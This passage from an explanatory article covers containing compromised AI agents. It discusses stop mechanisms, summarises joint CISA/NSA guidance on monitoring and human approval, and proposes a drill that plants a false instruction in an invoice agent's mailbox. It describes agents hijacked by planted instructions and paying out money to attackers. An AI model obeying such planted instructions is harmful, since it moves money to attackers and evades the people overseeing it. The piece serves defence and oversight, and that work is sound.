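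A malicious stop of the invoice agent would only delay payments, and being able to end a takeover quickly is worth that delay. The objection is stronger for an agent that helps run a hospital or a power network, because stopping it could endanger people. Such an agent needs either a reduced mode that keeps essential functions going under simple rules or staff who can take over within minutes. A system with neither is not ready to depend on an agent.

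### What the joint guidance asks for

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released the joint guidance on 1 May with the National Security Agency and partners abroad. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" over efficiency. An agent that pays invoices unsupervised would not meet that standard. After the gym case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice for individuals and recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

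For agents already at work, the guidance recommends live monitoring that can interrupt a task, and having agents stop and ask a person by default when they are uncertain. It also recommends limiting how fast and how long an agent can work, which reduces the harm even when nobody notices a takeover. Firms should write procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent, and test them.

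The guidance is voluntary and sets no target for how quickly a firm should notice a takeover or revoke access. A firm can set its own by holding a drill. It could plant a harmless false instruction in the invoice agent's mailbox without warning the staff, then time how long they take to notice it and revoke every credential the agent holds. If that takes four hours, a real attacker could steal roughly as much as the agent can pay out in four hours.
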